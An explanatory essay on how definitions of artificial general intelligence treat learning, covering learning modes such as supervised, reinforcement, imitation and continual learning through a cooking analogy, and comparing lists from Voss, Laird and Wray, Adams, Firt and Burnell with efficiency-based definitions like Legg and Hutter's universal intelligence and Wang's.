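# Defining artificial general intelligence by how a system learns

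## The learning modes and how they entered definitions of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with intelligence of human breadth. Researchers use the term to distinguish such a machine from "narrow" AI, which is built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or diagnosing a disease. They disagree about what else AGI requires, and much of the disagreement is about whether general intelligence depends on what a machine can do or on what it can learn and how.

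Two tests in *What is AGI?*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), show the gap between the two answers. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an employment test, which a machine passes if it has the potential to completely automate economically important jobs. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the term AGI, proposed that a robot should enrol at a university, take classes as human students do and earn a degree. A machine built with every job skill already in place could pass Nilsson's test without learning anything more. Goertzel's robot has to learn the course material during its studies, unless it already knows it.

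### One cook, many ways to learn

A learning mode is a way of acquiring knowledge or skill, and people combine several. *Toward a 'Standard Model' of Machine Learning* (Hu and Xing, 2021) gives the example of a language learner, who reads and listens, studies grammar, makes mistakes that a teacher corrects, notices how others react in conversation, and uses knowledge of a language learned earlier. Machine learning has mostly developed a separate family of methods for each form of experience. Learning to cook can illustrate all of these modes.

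Supervised learning is learning from examples that come with the right answers. For instance, the cook might taste a hundred sauces, each labelled with its name, and afterwards be able to name a sauce without the label. The answer may be a category, such as which sauce it is, or a number, such as how many minutes a joint of meat needs to cook.

Without the cards, the cook can still notice that some sauces taste of butter and others of tomato, and sort them into groups. This is unsupervised learning, which finds structure in unlabelled data. Maximum likelihood, a standard training method, adjusts a model to make the examples it has seen as probable as possible. With cards, it minimises the average of −log p(x, y) over the examples, where x is the sauce and y is its name. Without cards, y is unknown, so the model must add up the probabilities over every name the sauce might have, and the quantity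 to minimise becomes −log Σ_y p(x, y). Hu and Xing explain that this sum usually makes direct optimisation intractable. Researchers therefore use approximate methods or procedures such as expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating how likely each possible label is and refitting the model to those estimates.

In self-supervised learning, the correct answers come from the data itself, so nobody has to write labels. The cook covers one ingredient in a printed recipe, guesses it from the others, and looks. *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (2026), an overview of the field, places this between supervised and unsupervised learning, since there is a right answer to check against but no human teacher provided it. Developers use the same method in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model predicts the next piece of a text,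 and its prediction is compared with the piece that actually comes next.

In reinforcement learning, the learner finds out which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. Suppose a cook serves a dish and the diners score it. The score measures how good the dish was but doesn't show what the cook should have done instead, so the cook has to vary the seasoning or the timing and see how the scores change. *Toward General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as trial-and-error interaction with a changing environment.

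The cook might also learn by imitation, standing beside a chef and copying what the chef does. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the psychologists' term for this, observational learning. Imitation is close to supervised learning, because a developer can record an expert's movements and treat each one as the right answer for its situation.

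A cook can also learn from instruction, by reading a recipe or being told to take the pan off the heat before adding the eggs. One such sentence can prevent a dozen curdled custards, but instruction works only for a learner who already understands the language.

Language models have another learning mode, called in-context learning, which has no very good human counterpart. The model picks up a task from the material in its current input. For example, a user pastes in three menus in the style of a certain restaurant, and the model writes a fourth. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change, so it doesn't retain what it picked up once that input is gone.

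Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills over time without losing old ones. For example, a cook trained in French kitchens can spend two years on Thai food and still know how to make a hollandaise. Retaining old knowledge is hard for neural networks because training on a new task can erase what they learned from earlier ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2019) mention two workarounds in *Cumulative Learning*. Engineers can freeze the part of the system that holds the old knowledge, or they can save the old training data and keep training on it, which takes more memory and time as the number of tasks grows.

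The last mode is transfer, which is using what was learned on one task to learn or perform another. A cook who has mastered pastry will usually learn to bake bread faster than a beginner. Many writers treat transfer as central to general intelligence. The MIRI post illustrates this with an imaginary "Kludge AI", a single system that combines the best narrow programs. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most, and what it learned in one domain would not necessarily help it in any other.

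### What the lists mix together

People who write about AGI often list these terms together. In one common version, a general system learns from big data, without supervision and by reinforcement, but these three items are not all of the same kind.

Published lists have the same problem. *Future Trends for Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), a taxonomy of AI and AGI, lists six basic ways of learning: supervised, unsupervised, semi-supervised (a few labelled examples among many unlabelled ones), reinforcement, ensemble and deep learning. *AGI* (2023), a paper about education, names deep learning, reinforcement learning and unsupervised learning as ways AGI systems can learn. But deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers, and a developer can train such a network with labels, with rewards or with neither. Ensemble learning combines the answers of several models. Both lists therefore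 mix the kind of feedback a system learns from with the way the system is built.

Big data is an even clearer case, because the term refers to a quantity. Ten million dishes labeled with their names can be used for supervised learning, and the same dishes without names can be used for unsupervised learning. If diners have scored the dishes, a cook can learn from the scores as rewards. Having data is also not the same as learning. *The Machine Learning Landscape*, a chapter in an O'Reilly textbook, opens by asking whether a computer has learned anything when someone downloads a copy of every Wikipedia article onto it. The computer has stored a great deal, but it can do nothing new until a learning process extracts something from the text.

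Learning modes also differ in timing. An earlier edition of O'Reilly's *The Machine Learning Landscape* sorts systems by separate criteria, including whether they train with human supervision and whether they can learn incrementally, on the fly ("online"), or only in one go ("batch"). Because these criteria are separate, a program that recommends recipes may be both supervised and online.

Thórisson and colleagues found always-on learning described as "lifelong", "perpetual", "never-ending", "incremental", "online" and "continual", and most of these terms overlap only partly. They describe a range from learners that have all the data available throughout training to learners that update their model using only the current model and the newest item, without access to earlier data. Even a "lifelong" learner may not be learning most of the time. One system they cite starts a new learning phase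 only when it meets an inconsistency or a surprise.

The table sorts the usual terms by what they describe.

| Term | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Big data | How much material the learner gets |
| Supervised, unsupervised, self-supervised, reinforcement, imitation, instruction | What the learner has to go on: answers, raw data, rewards, someone to copy, or words |
| Batch, online, in-context, continual | When learning happens, and whether it lasts |
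| Transfer | How learning one task bears on another |
| Multimodal | The type of data, such as text, images or sound |
| Deep, ensemble | How engineers build the learner |

Hu and Xing's work gives some theoretical support for keeping the second row apart from the third. They wrote a single equation for the goal of learning, with one term for the experience available, one for how well the model fits, and one for the model's uncertainty. Different choices for these terms produce the standard objectives of supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, among others. If that is right, these modes differ largely in the information available to the learner. Continual learning in complex, changing environments did not fit the equation, and Hu and Xing left it for future work.

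### Training a system and what the trained system can learn

Statements such as "The system learns by reinforcement" are also ambiguous, which is a more serious problem than the mixed lists. They may describe how a developer made the system or what the finished system can do.

A company could train a kitchen robot in simulation, using reinforcement learning on millions of scored meals, then freeze its weights and sell it. Reinforcement learning would have produced all of the robot's skill, but the robot could no longer learn from reward. If its owner rated the soup one star out of five every evening, the robot would keep making the same soup.

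A system can also end up with a learning mode that its training didn't use. A language model trained only to predict text may be able to follow a recipe that somebody invented this morning, once the recipe is in its input. It then learns from instruction in use, although its developer never set out to teach it by instruction. The modes used in training are therefore a poor guide to the modes a system has afterwards, and identifying those requires examining the finished system.

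When Thórisson and colleagues surveyed machine-learning systems in 2019, most were like the robot in this respect. Many could learn only in a single phase at the start of their lives, before they were put to use. A few experimental designs learned constantly. In 2026 Burnell and colleagues observed that many systems still learned only during training or in context. They added that robust and adaptive behaviour requires systems that learn new things over time and retain them.

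A definition of AGI also has to specify whether the learner is the individual machine or the whole process of development around it. If the company uses its customers' star ratings to train next year's model, next year's soup will improve, but the robot already in the kitchen will have learned nothing from the ratings. Somebody who says that "the AI learns from its users" may mean either the robot or the development process.

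"AGI learns by reinforcement" can mean two things. It can be a prediction that people will build AGI partly through reinforcement learning, or a requirement that a system counts as AGI only if it can learn from reward once it exists. Only the requirement belongs in a definition. The passage on learning in *AGI* can be read either way, as can similar passages in other works.

### How learning got into the term

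The idea of making a machine intelligent by teaching it is much older than the term AGI. Turing (1950) proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. He thought the machine would need instruction in some language as well as rewards and punishments, because a teacher using only rewards and punishments can convey no more information than the number given.

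Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland first used the term in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can be used in almost any part of industrial or military operations that would otherwise require human intelligence. His examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. The word "acquire" brings learning into the definition, but the main criterion is whether a system can replace human brains. Gubrud saw an advantage in manufacturers being able to copy such a machine without putting each copy through a twenty-year education, which means that every copy after the first would have the knowledge without having learned it.

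Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, came up with the same phrase independently. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date the suggestion to 2001. Nobody involved knew of Gubrud's paper until years later. The phrase was in use by August 2002, when *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), a chapter by the AI developer Peter Voss, went online as part of the forthcoming book *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*.

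*Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) included learning in its definition of AGI. It described AGI, "loosely speaking", as systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about when they were created. The last condition excludes a machine that has only built-in solutions to tasks its makers foresaw, however many there are, but it does not specify how a system must learn. Goertzel and Pennachin also rejected the term "Human-Level Intelligence" because they doubted that anyone could define it for systems quite unlike humans in design.

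Goertzel and the AI researcher Pei Wang made the role of learning even clearer in their definition, which Wang (2007) repeats in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field: an AGI "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". He contrasts this with the now widely accepted view that a general system is one that can solve the problems humans can solve. A newborn child would do rather well by Goertzel and Wang's definition but very badly by the other.

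None of these early definitions names a learning mode. Machine learning researchers, who already classified their methods by mode, seem to have introduced them. *Towards Artificial General Intelligence* (2016), a researcher's blog post, lists the learning abilities a general-purpose algorithm should have, including learning from several types of data and through feedback. In 2021, AI100, Stanford's long-running study of artificial intelligence, named self-supervised learning and continual learning among the capabilities whose progress was making AI more general.

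Current definitions of AGI fall into three families:

- A learning-mode definition lists the ways of learning that a system must have. Google DeepMind's framework contains such a list, and Voss had put the underlying idea in its broadest form, as "the ability to learn anything".
- A learning-efficiency definition measures intelligence by how quickly, or from how little experience, a system learns new tasks, as the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019.
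- A performance definition asks what a system can do, however it came to do it. OpenAI's charter of 2018, which METR's *AGI* quotes in a short survey of definitions, asks for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

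## AGI as a list of learning modes

Nobody can directly check whether a machine has "the ability to learn anything", because that would mean testing it on everything. A list of learning modes makes the idea more concrete. The argument for defining AGI this way starts from the fact that situations differ in what they offer a learner.

A cook who wants to serve pufferfish, which has poisonous organs, needs instruction from someone who knows what to cut out, because learning by trial and error could kill a customer. Instruction helps much less with kneading bread, because the feel of good dough is hard to put into words, so the cook has to practise. An apprentice can learn a chef's knife work by watching, even if the chef can't explain it. A cook who wants to invent a dish has to experiment, because there is nothing to copy yet.

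People cope with all of these situations because they can change how they learn. A machine that learned only from reward would do well where mistakes did little harm and feedback was frequent, but badly where one mistake could be fatal, as with eating pufferfish. A machine of human breadth would have to handle the full range of situations, so if it lacked one of the ways people learn, there would be things people could learn that it couldn't. One reason to prefer a list of learning modes to a list of skills is that new jobs and tools appear every year, so a list of skills is never complete, whereas the ways of learning seem to be few and fairly stable.

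*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues, 2012), a roadmap that grew out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee, gives examples that support this. It says that engineers would have to reprogram much of Watson, IBM's quiz-show system, to move it into healthcare or call centres, and compares this to performing brain surgery on a person who faces a new kind of task. It also discusses a remark by Steve Wozniak of Apple, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. A ten-year-old could do this in the vast majority of homes after a week of watching and practising. Engineers could give a robot a database of every coffee machine on the market, but programming its movements for each machine in each kitchen would be impractical. The robot would almost certainly have to learn from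 examples and practice, and transfer what it had learned.

Learning modes can also strengthen one another. In one task proposed by Adams and colleagues, a system learns to build a structure, such as a pyramid, out of blocks. The task requires it to learn faster from imitation, reward and spoken instruction together than from imitation and reward alone.

### The main lists

In 2002, Voss called for learning that is autonomous, goal-directed and adaptive. An autonomous learner picks up patterns from exposure to sensory input alone, which he called unsupervised learning, and explores and experiments, which he called self-supervised learning. As the term is used now, self-supervised learning involves no exploration. A goal-directed learner selects what to learn according to its goals, because the world contains far more detail than any system can use. An adaptive learner fits new knowledge into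 what it already knows and adjusts when its goals or surroundings change.

These three adjectives mostly describe how a learner behaves, rather than where it gets its information. Voss lists the learning modes later in the chapter, where he explains what he means by acquiring knowledge. A system may take knowledge in through its senses, get it from a teacher, discover it by exploring, or produce it internally by association and categorisation. His prototype also adjusted its responses by reinforcement learning. Voss accepted that generality limits performance on individual tasks. He argued that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would not have become chess champion if it had also had to learn language and direct air traffic.

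Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Concepts is All You Need*, give a much longer list. It has about a dozen items:

- learning from a single instance
- clustering and association
- generalisation
- "aping", or imitation
- stimulus and response
- reinforcement
- exploration, whether random or structured
- guidance by a human
- instructions
- "zero-shot" learning, by which they mean implicit inference
- explicit reasoning
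- study, by reading or viewing

They add that learning must be lifelong and incremental, and that most of it should happen without a human in the loop. They write that an effective AGI design must implement all of these requirements.

Several items on the list overlap. Instruction is one form of human guidance, and a person can imitate something after seeing a single example. Explicit reasoning fits the word "learning" least well, since someone who works out an answer has received no new information. But its place on the list is defensible, because a cook who works out why a sauce keeps splitting knows something new.

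Laird and Wray (2010), in *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*, derived twelve requirements for a cognitive architecture, which is a design for a whole mind, with its memories, learning mechanisms and ways of making decisions. They began with eight characteristics of environments, tasks and agents. For example, the environment changes, tasks can be novel, and the agent exists for a long time. Two of the requirements are that the architecture support "diverse, comprehensive learning" and "incremental, online learning", though neither names a specific mode of learning. Unlike most of the longer lists, this one bases its entries on the kind of world the agent inhabits. For instance, an agent with a short life in a fixed world would have little use for online learning.

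Adams and colleagues adopted these requirements with one change. Laird and Wray had required a fixed structure for all tasks. Adams and colleagues required only that new tasks not need reprogramming, so a system may change its own structure dramatically as long as no programmer does it. They also listed fourteen areas of human competence. The area for learning has five entries: imitation, reinforcement, dialogue, media and experimentation. Learning from media could mean working through a school textbook, from simple problems to advanced ones, using the techniques it describes. Language acquisition is listed under communication instead, and forming new concepts under building and creation.

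For their overall goal, they quoted Nilsson. A machine could pass his employment test with every job skill built in, but he argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do.

*The missing G* (Firt, 2020) centres its definition of AGI on one learning mode, unsupervised learning. Firt started from earlier definitions, including Voss's, and noticed that almost every thinker emphasised learning. His "first-phase" AGI learns any problem domain without supervision, meaning that nobody tells it what kind of model to use or which features of its surroundings matter. It transfers what it has learned to other domains, and it also needs understanding, some creativity, and abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation from partial evidence).

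He also expects unsupervised learning to let a system learn from very few examples, or none. But learning without labels is separate from learning from few examples, since an unlabeled dataset can still be enormous. The technique he cites as promising, the generative adversarial network, usually trains on large datasets. In such a network, one part produces imitations of the data and another part tries to distinguish them from the real data.

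The most recent list comes from Burnell and colleagues, who treat learning as one of ten human cognitive faculties and name six kinds that an AGI should be able to employ:

- Concept formation is abstracting the key features of things into categories and concepts.
- Associative learning connects things that appear together.
- Reinforcement learning uses the consequences of actions.
- Observational learning means watching others perform a task.
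- Procedural learning means acquiring a skill by performing or practising it.
- Language learning covers vocabulary and syntax, including those of programming languages.

These categories come from psychology, so they don't include "supervised" and "unsupervised". The general definition of learning includes study and instruction, but the six categories don't. Burnell and colleagues also separate learning from what a system already knows. A model's knowledge of forty languages counts as memory, and only its ability to pick up another counts as learning. A system that recalls old facts but can't update them has a learning failure, while one that learns a fact and later loses it has a memory failure.

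The table compares the lists. A dash means that the list doesn't name the item as a way of learning.

| Way of learning | Voss | Voss and Jovanović | Laird and Wray | Adams and colleagues | Firt | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new things once built | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In a footnote |
| Exposure or association, without a teacher | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
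| Reward | In the prototype | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Instruction | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | In the general definition |
| Exploration or experiment | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Imitation or observation | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Books and other media | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | In the general definition |
| Explicit reasoning | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Transfer between domains | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
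| Practice | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Language learning | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

No mode appears in every column. Laird and Wray name none, and the other five lists have no mode in common. The only row they all share is the top one, the requirement that the finished system can learn things its makers didn't put in. Goertzel and Pennachin had already stated that requirement in 2007 without naming any modes.

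The table doesn't include big data, although popular descriptions of AGI often start with it. Laird and Wray require an architecture to use large bodies of diverse knowledge, but a system might build these from modest amounts of data. Voss treated having too much data as a problem that a system must solve by choosing what to attend to. Voss and Jovanović wanted a carefully designed curriculum instead of massive uncurated data.

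### Techniques in the place of abilities

Some surveys fill the list with current machine-learning techniques. The education paper *AGI* begins its passage on learning with the ability to learn from experience and adapt to tasks, then lists a mix of methods, including deep learning, as tools that make this possible. Its passage on planning is similar, with search, optimisation and game theory as the tools. Readers can easily mistake these tools for the abilities that AGI requires.

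Yue and Shyu (2023) come closer to making that mistake in *An overview of research on human-centered design*. They write that AI researchers see unsupervised learning as the key to AGI, and they give three techniques as examples. Autoencoders learn to compress data and reconstruct it, and deep belief networks learn patterns layer by layer. The third example is generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Firt also mentions.

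They were writing in March 2023, in the week OpenAI released GPT-4, and said the model had reached a very high level compared with the concept of AGI. GPT-4's breadth came from pretraining on text, which was not one of the three techniques they named. A definition of AGI based on those techniques would have excluded the most general system of the time because of how OpenAI trained it.

Yue and Shyu also write that a true AGI should be able to switch between domains of knowledge without supervision as its tasks and environment change. This is a better requirement than a list of techniques because a tester can look for it in the finished system, whatever technique produced it. A list of techniques describes training, and it goes out of date when developers find better techniques.

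### Separate abilities or different names for one

A list of abilities may count the same thing more than once. *Learning Fast and Slow* (Laird and Mohan, 2018) divides learning into two levels. The lower level consists of innate mechanisms that work automatically and that the learner can't switch on or off. The upper level consists of deliberate strategies, such as rehearsal, imitation, practice, reading and taking instruction.

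Someone who wants to remember a phone number may repeat it aloud several times. This strategy creates a series of experiences, and the automatic memory mechanisms then store the number, as they would with any other experience. Laird and Mohan hold that strategies contain no learning mechanisms of their own and only control what the existing mechanisms work on.

If this is right, Voss and Jovanović's dozen learning modes mix two levels. Association and reinforcement look like automatic mechanisms, while study and instruction are activities that supply those mechanisms with material.

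Laird and Mohan illustrate their view with Rosie, a robotic agent that learns from conversation with a human instructor. It has learned more than thirty puzzles and games, as well as navigation and delivery tasks. Rosie has no separate module for learning tasks or for transferring knowledge between them. It uses its knowledge of how to interpret instructions and the fixed learning mechanisms of Soar, the cognitive architecture it runs on. When Rosie doesn't know the goal of a game, Soar detects the gap and Rosie asks the instructor. After a task that needed instruction, Rosie replays the episode from memory and analyses why those steps led to success. It learns a task significantly faster when the task shares concepts or subgoals with earlier ones.

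A list of learning modes can also group different behaviors under one label, such as "imitation". Laird and Mohan point out that a young animal may imitate because of an innate drive, without aiming to learn, while a person may choose to imitate an expert in order to learn.

The modes are probably not all names for one ability. Laird and Mohan expect a general agent to have many automatic mechanisms, each suited to a different type of data. Burnell and colleagues cite research showing that people can learn skills independently of learning facts, which suggests that at least those two kinds of learning depend on different mechanisms. The modes most likely come from a limited set of mechanisms and an open-ended set of strategies for using them.

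People acquire many learning strategies during their lives. Spacing out study over time is effective, for example, but many people learn this only when somebody tells them. They weren't less intelligent before they knew it. It therefore seems more reasonable for a definition of AGI to require the learning mechanisms and the ability to pick up or invent strategies than to require particular strategies from the start.

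The two levels are also a problem for Voss's earlier definition. Voss placed dogs and people on one continuum of adaptability, but Laird and Mohan hypothesize that only humans use deliberate learning strategies. If they are right, a dog has no learning at the upper level, and a list that includes study and instruction describes human intelligence specifically.

A defender of the lists can answer that the mechanisms don't matter. Burnell and colleagues say explicitly that their taxonomy concerns what a system can accomplish, not how. An agent with all of Rosie's mechanisms but no idea how to interpret a demonstration would fail to learn by watching, and the failure would matter to its owner even though no mechanism was missing. This is a good answer, and it supports using the items on a list as things to check, but a defender who gives it can no longer suggest that the list is an inventory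 of the parts of a general mind.

### Which modes are necessary

The argument from human versatility holds only if a learner without one of the modes will fail where people succeed. But some people lack one of the modes, and nobody concludes that they aren't generally intelligent.

Voss has argued that full senses and movement aren't essential to developing AGI, citing the achievements of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed for much of his life. Voss and Jovanović later called this the "Helen Hawking" model of AGI, meaning a powerful cognitive system with very limited senses and dexterity. They suggested that a highly effective AGI might need little more than a view of a computer screen, some text or sound, and control of a mouse and keyboard.

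The examples of Keller and Hawking show that a person can use the same learning modes with much less input or output, but not that the modes themselves are optional. Keller could not see or hear, but she learned from instruction and by association through touch. Hawking lost the ability to move normally only as an adult, after years of learning with a working body. Voss and Jovanović acknowledge that blind people get a sense of depth from touch and sound, while a system confined to a screen may have none.

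Amnesia is a closer test because it can remove a way of learning while leaving the senses intact. Some people with severe amnesia retain almost no new facts but still improve at a manual skill with practice. They can reason and hold a conversation, and it would be strange to say that they lack human intelligence, but they would find it very hard to learn a new profession. Their case therefore supports the practical half of the argument, that losing a mode of learning prevents people from doing some things that others can do. It counts against the further inference that someone who can't learn some things isn't generally intelligent.

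The difference arises partly because the lists describe what people as a group can do. An individual may fall short in one respect and still clearly have human intelligence. Anyone defining AGI has to decide whether the machine must match a typical individual or have every ability that is normal for the species. The lists mostly assume the latter.

Machines may also be able to replace some human learning modes with abilities that people lack. Voss mentioned instant learning on demand and direct connections to databases. A robot that can load another robot's skill has less need to learn it by watching. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition probably won't be relevant to artificial systems. The modes a machine needs therefore depend on what it has to do and what else it can use, so they can't be determined in advance from a list of human learning modes.

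The two groups with the most similar approaches disagree about whether their criteria are necessary. Laird and Wray presented their requirements as necessary for human-level intelligence, though not yet sufficient. Adams and colleagues adopted those requirements but wrote that most likely neither these nor their own competencies are necessary or sufficient.

They agree on sufficiency, at least. A developer could write one program that learns by imitation, another that learns from reward and a third that reads textbooks, then add a switch to choose among them. The result would have every learning mode on the list. Adams and colleagues discuss this "big switch statement" and don't rule it out, noting that each specialised program could still learn a great deal. But what one program learned might be useless to the others. The pyramid task partly guards against this, because a system does well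 on it only if it combines what it gets from several modes.

### How good a learner has to be

A list of modes also leaves open how well a system must learn in each. If having a mode at all is enough, the requirement is very weak. A dog learns by association and from reward, and a language model that needed ten thousand examples to learn one new word would technically be capable of language learning.

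None of the lists sets a level for each mode. Adams and colleagues offer rough marks for progress. A system that performed well in 25% of the competency areas, across several scenarios, could reasonably claim "interesting AGI progress". At 50% the progress would be very substantial, and at 90% the system would be "almost there". But these percentages measure how many areas a system performs well in, and whoever designs the tasks decides what performing well means.

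Burnell and colleagues would compare systems with a sample of people on each faculty as a whole. The simplest scoring method they mention combines results from all the tasks within a faculty. Suppose a system scored 90 out of 100 on five of the six kinds of learning and zero on observational learning. With equal weights, its average would be 75, which might put it ahead of most people on "learning" even though it couldn't learn anything by watching.

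Nobody has filled the gap, for good reasons. The modes have no common unit. Learning from examples is naturally measured in examples, practice in hours and reinforcement in trials, and it isn't obvious how many trials equal an hour of practice. People also vary widely in how well they learn in each mode, so "human level" covers a wide range. Fair comparisons between people and machines are difficult too. Laird and Mohan point out that an AI system that needs thousands of trials is often learning from scratch, while a person who learns in one attempt is drawing on extensive existing knowledge. Goertzel's 2014 survey, also called *Artificial General Intelligence*, found the same difficulty across the field. Tests for having reached human level can be fairly simple, such as whether a robot can graduate from university, but measures of partial progress remained controversial.

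The usual reply is that such a list is a guide for research, not a pass mark, and some of its proponents did intend it that way. Laird and Wray thought that researchers would communicate better by stating requirements than by comparing the designs of their architectures. Adams and colleagues called the requirements a convenient point of departure and wanted people with very different approaches to work on common tasks. A missing threshold does little harm for that purpose. A team whose robot can't learn from a demonstration knows what to work on next, even if no one has decided how quickly an AGI should learn from one.

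The reply is less convincing for Voss and Jovanović, who write that AGI designs "must" implement their requirements, and even a guide can mislead. Adams and colleagues chose not to order their competencies, because deep learning researchers tend to begin with perception and logic researchers with language, so any order would have favoured one camp. They also expected each school of AGI research to produce a slightly different list. Voss and Jovanović's list supports this, since it requires knowledge to take the form of vectors with a schema, which is a feature of the system Voss's company builds. A rival's system that used another form would fail that requirement even if it learned equally well.

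Anyone who wants a pass mark has to add a quantity to the list, such as the number of demonstrations a system may watch before it can make coffee. That quantity then largely determines which systems meet the definition. A machine that needs three demonstrations and one that needs three million both learn by imitation, but most people would call only the first a good learner.

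## AGI as efficiency of learning

Learning-efficiency definitions of AGI focus on how quickly a system masters something new and how little experience it needs, which a list of learning modes leaves out. Whether the system learned from demonstrations, rewards or a textbook matters much less in these definitions.

Psychologists had similar ideas long before AI researchers did. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions, including "the capacity to acquire capacity", and asked whether a young child, who adapts quickly but can do very little yet, is as intelligent as an adult. They thought this was a question of timescale. Someone who solves a hard problem immediately may only be drawing on experience, and someone who solves it after an enormously long time may only have tried every possible answer. They concluded that intelligence is the ability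 to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. Their formula for intelligence doesn't measure speed of learning directly, however, and later definitions differ from it mainly on this point.

### Reward across all computable environments

Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI, and Marcus Hutter, later a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, defined intelligence informally as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal version, the agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to work out from the history so far which actions bring reward. Its universal intelligence is:

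Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses an action given the history so far.
- μ is one environment, such as a game of chess or a coin-guessing game.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
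- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be marked wrong in an intelligence test.

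*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to weight those environments. Occam's razor gives simpler environments more weight, so an agent that did very well in complicated environments and badly in simple ones would get a low score.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score for a related reason. It gets high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue gets almost no reward elsewhere. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action that has brought the most reward, and otherwise it acts at random. This learner would lose to Deep Blue at chess, but its universal intelligence is higher because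 it can learn simple regularities almost anywhere.

Learning affects the score only through the reward it brings. Legg and Hutter give the example of an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn and sticks to it. Another agent explores for 80 turns, earning an average of 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by 90 to 36. The explorer draws level at turn 640 and leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000 turns. Which is better depends on how much early reward is worth compared with later reward. Legg and Hutter let each environment determine this. Each environment has a fixed total of reward to give, so one that gives most of it early favours the quick agent.

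A slow learner therefore loses reward while it is still learning. Legg and Hutter point this out, and call an agent that learns fast from past data "data efficient". But an agent with the right behaviour built in from the start loses nothing, and the formula has no term that distinguishes it from a fast learner. Summing over many environments limits this kind of cheating. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so to do well across many of them it has to respond to evidence, which amounts to learning.

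Legg and Hutter also chose not to count the computing resources an agent uses when judging its intelligence. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They were willing to call an enormous look-up table intelligent if it worked in a wide enough range of environments.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to derive a practical test from Υ. The ranking of agents can also change with the choice of reference machine, the computer on which the programs' lengths are measured. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They did not assume that people would score well, because much of the human brain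 is specialised for processing information from the human senses, and they wondered whether some machine-learning algorithms might score higher than people.

### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) defines intelligence as a system's ability to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources", a wording he first published in 1995. This is narrower than the definition he shared with Goertzel, which required only the potential to solve any problem given proper experience.

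"Insufficient" here means that the system must meet three conditions. It must be finite, so it has to manage its own memory and processing power. It must work in real time, so a new task can arrive at any moment and a correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late. And it must be open, with no restriction on the content of what people may tell it or ask it to do. A cook on a busy evening meets all three conditions when a customer orders a dish the cook has never heard of. The cook has no recipe and no time to try every combination of ingredients, but still has to serve something.

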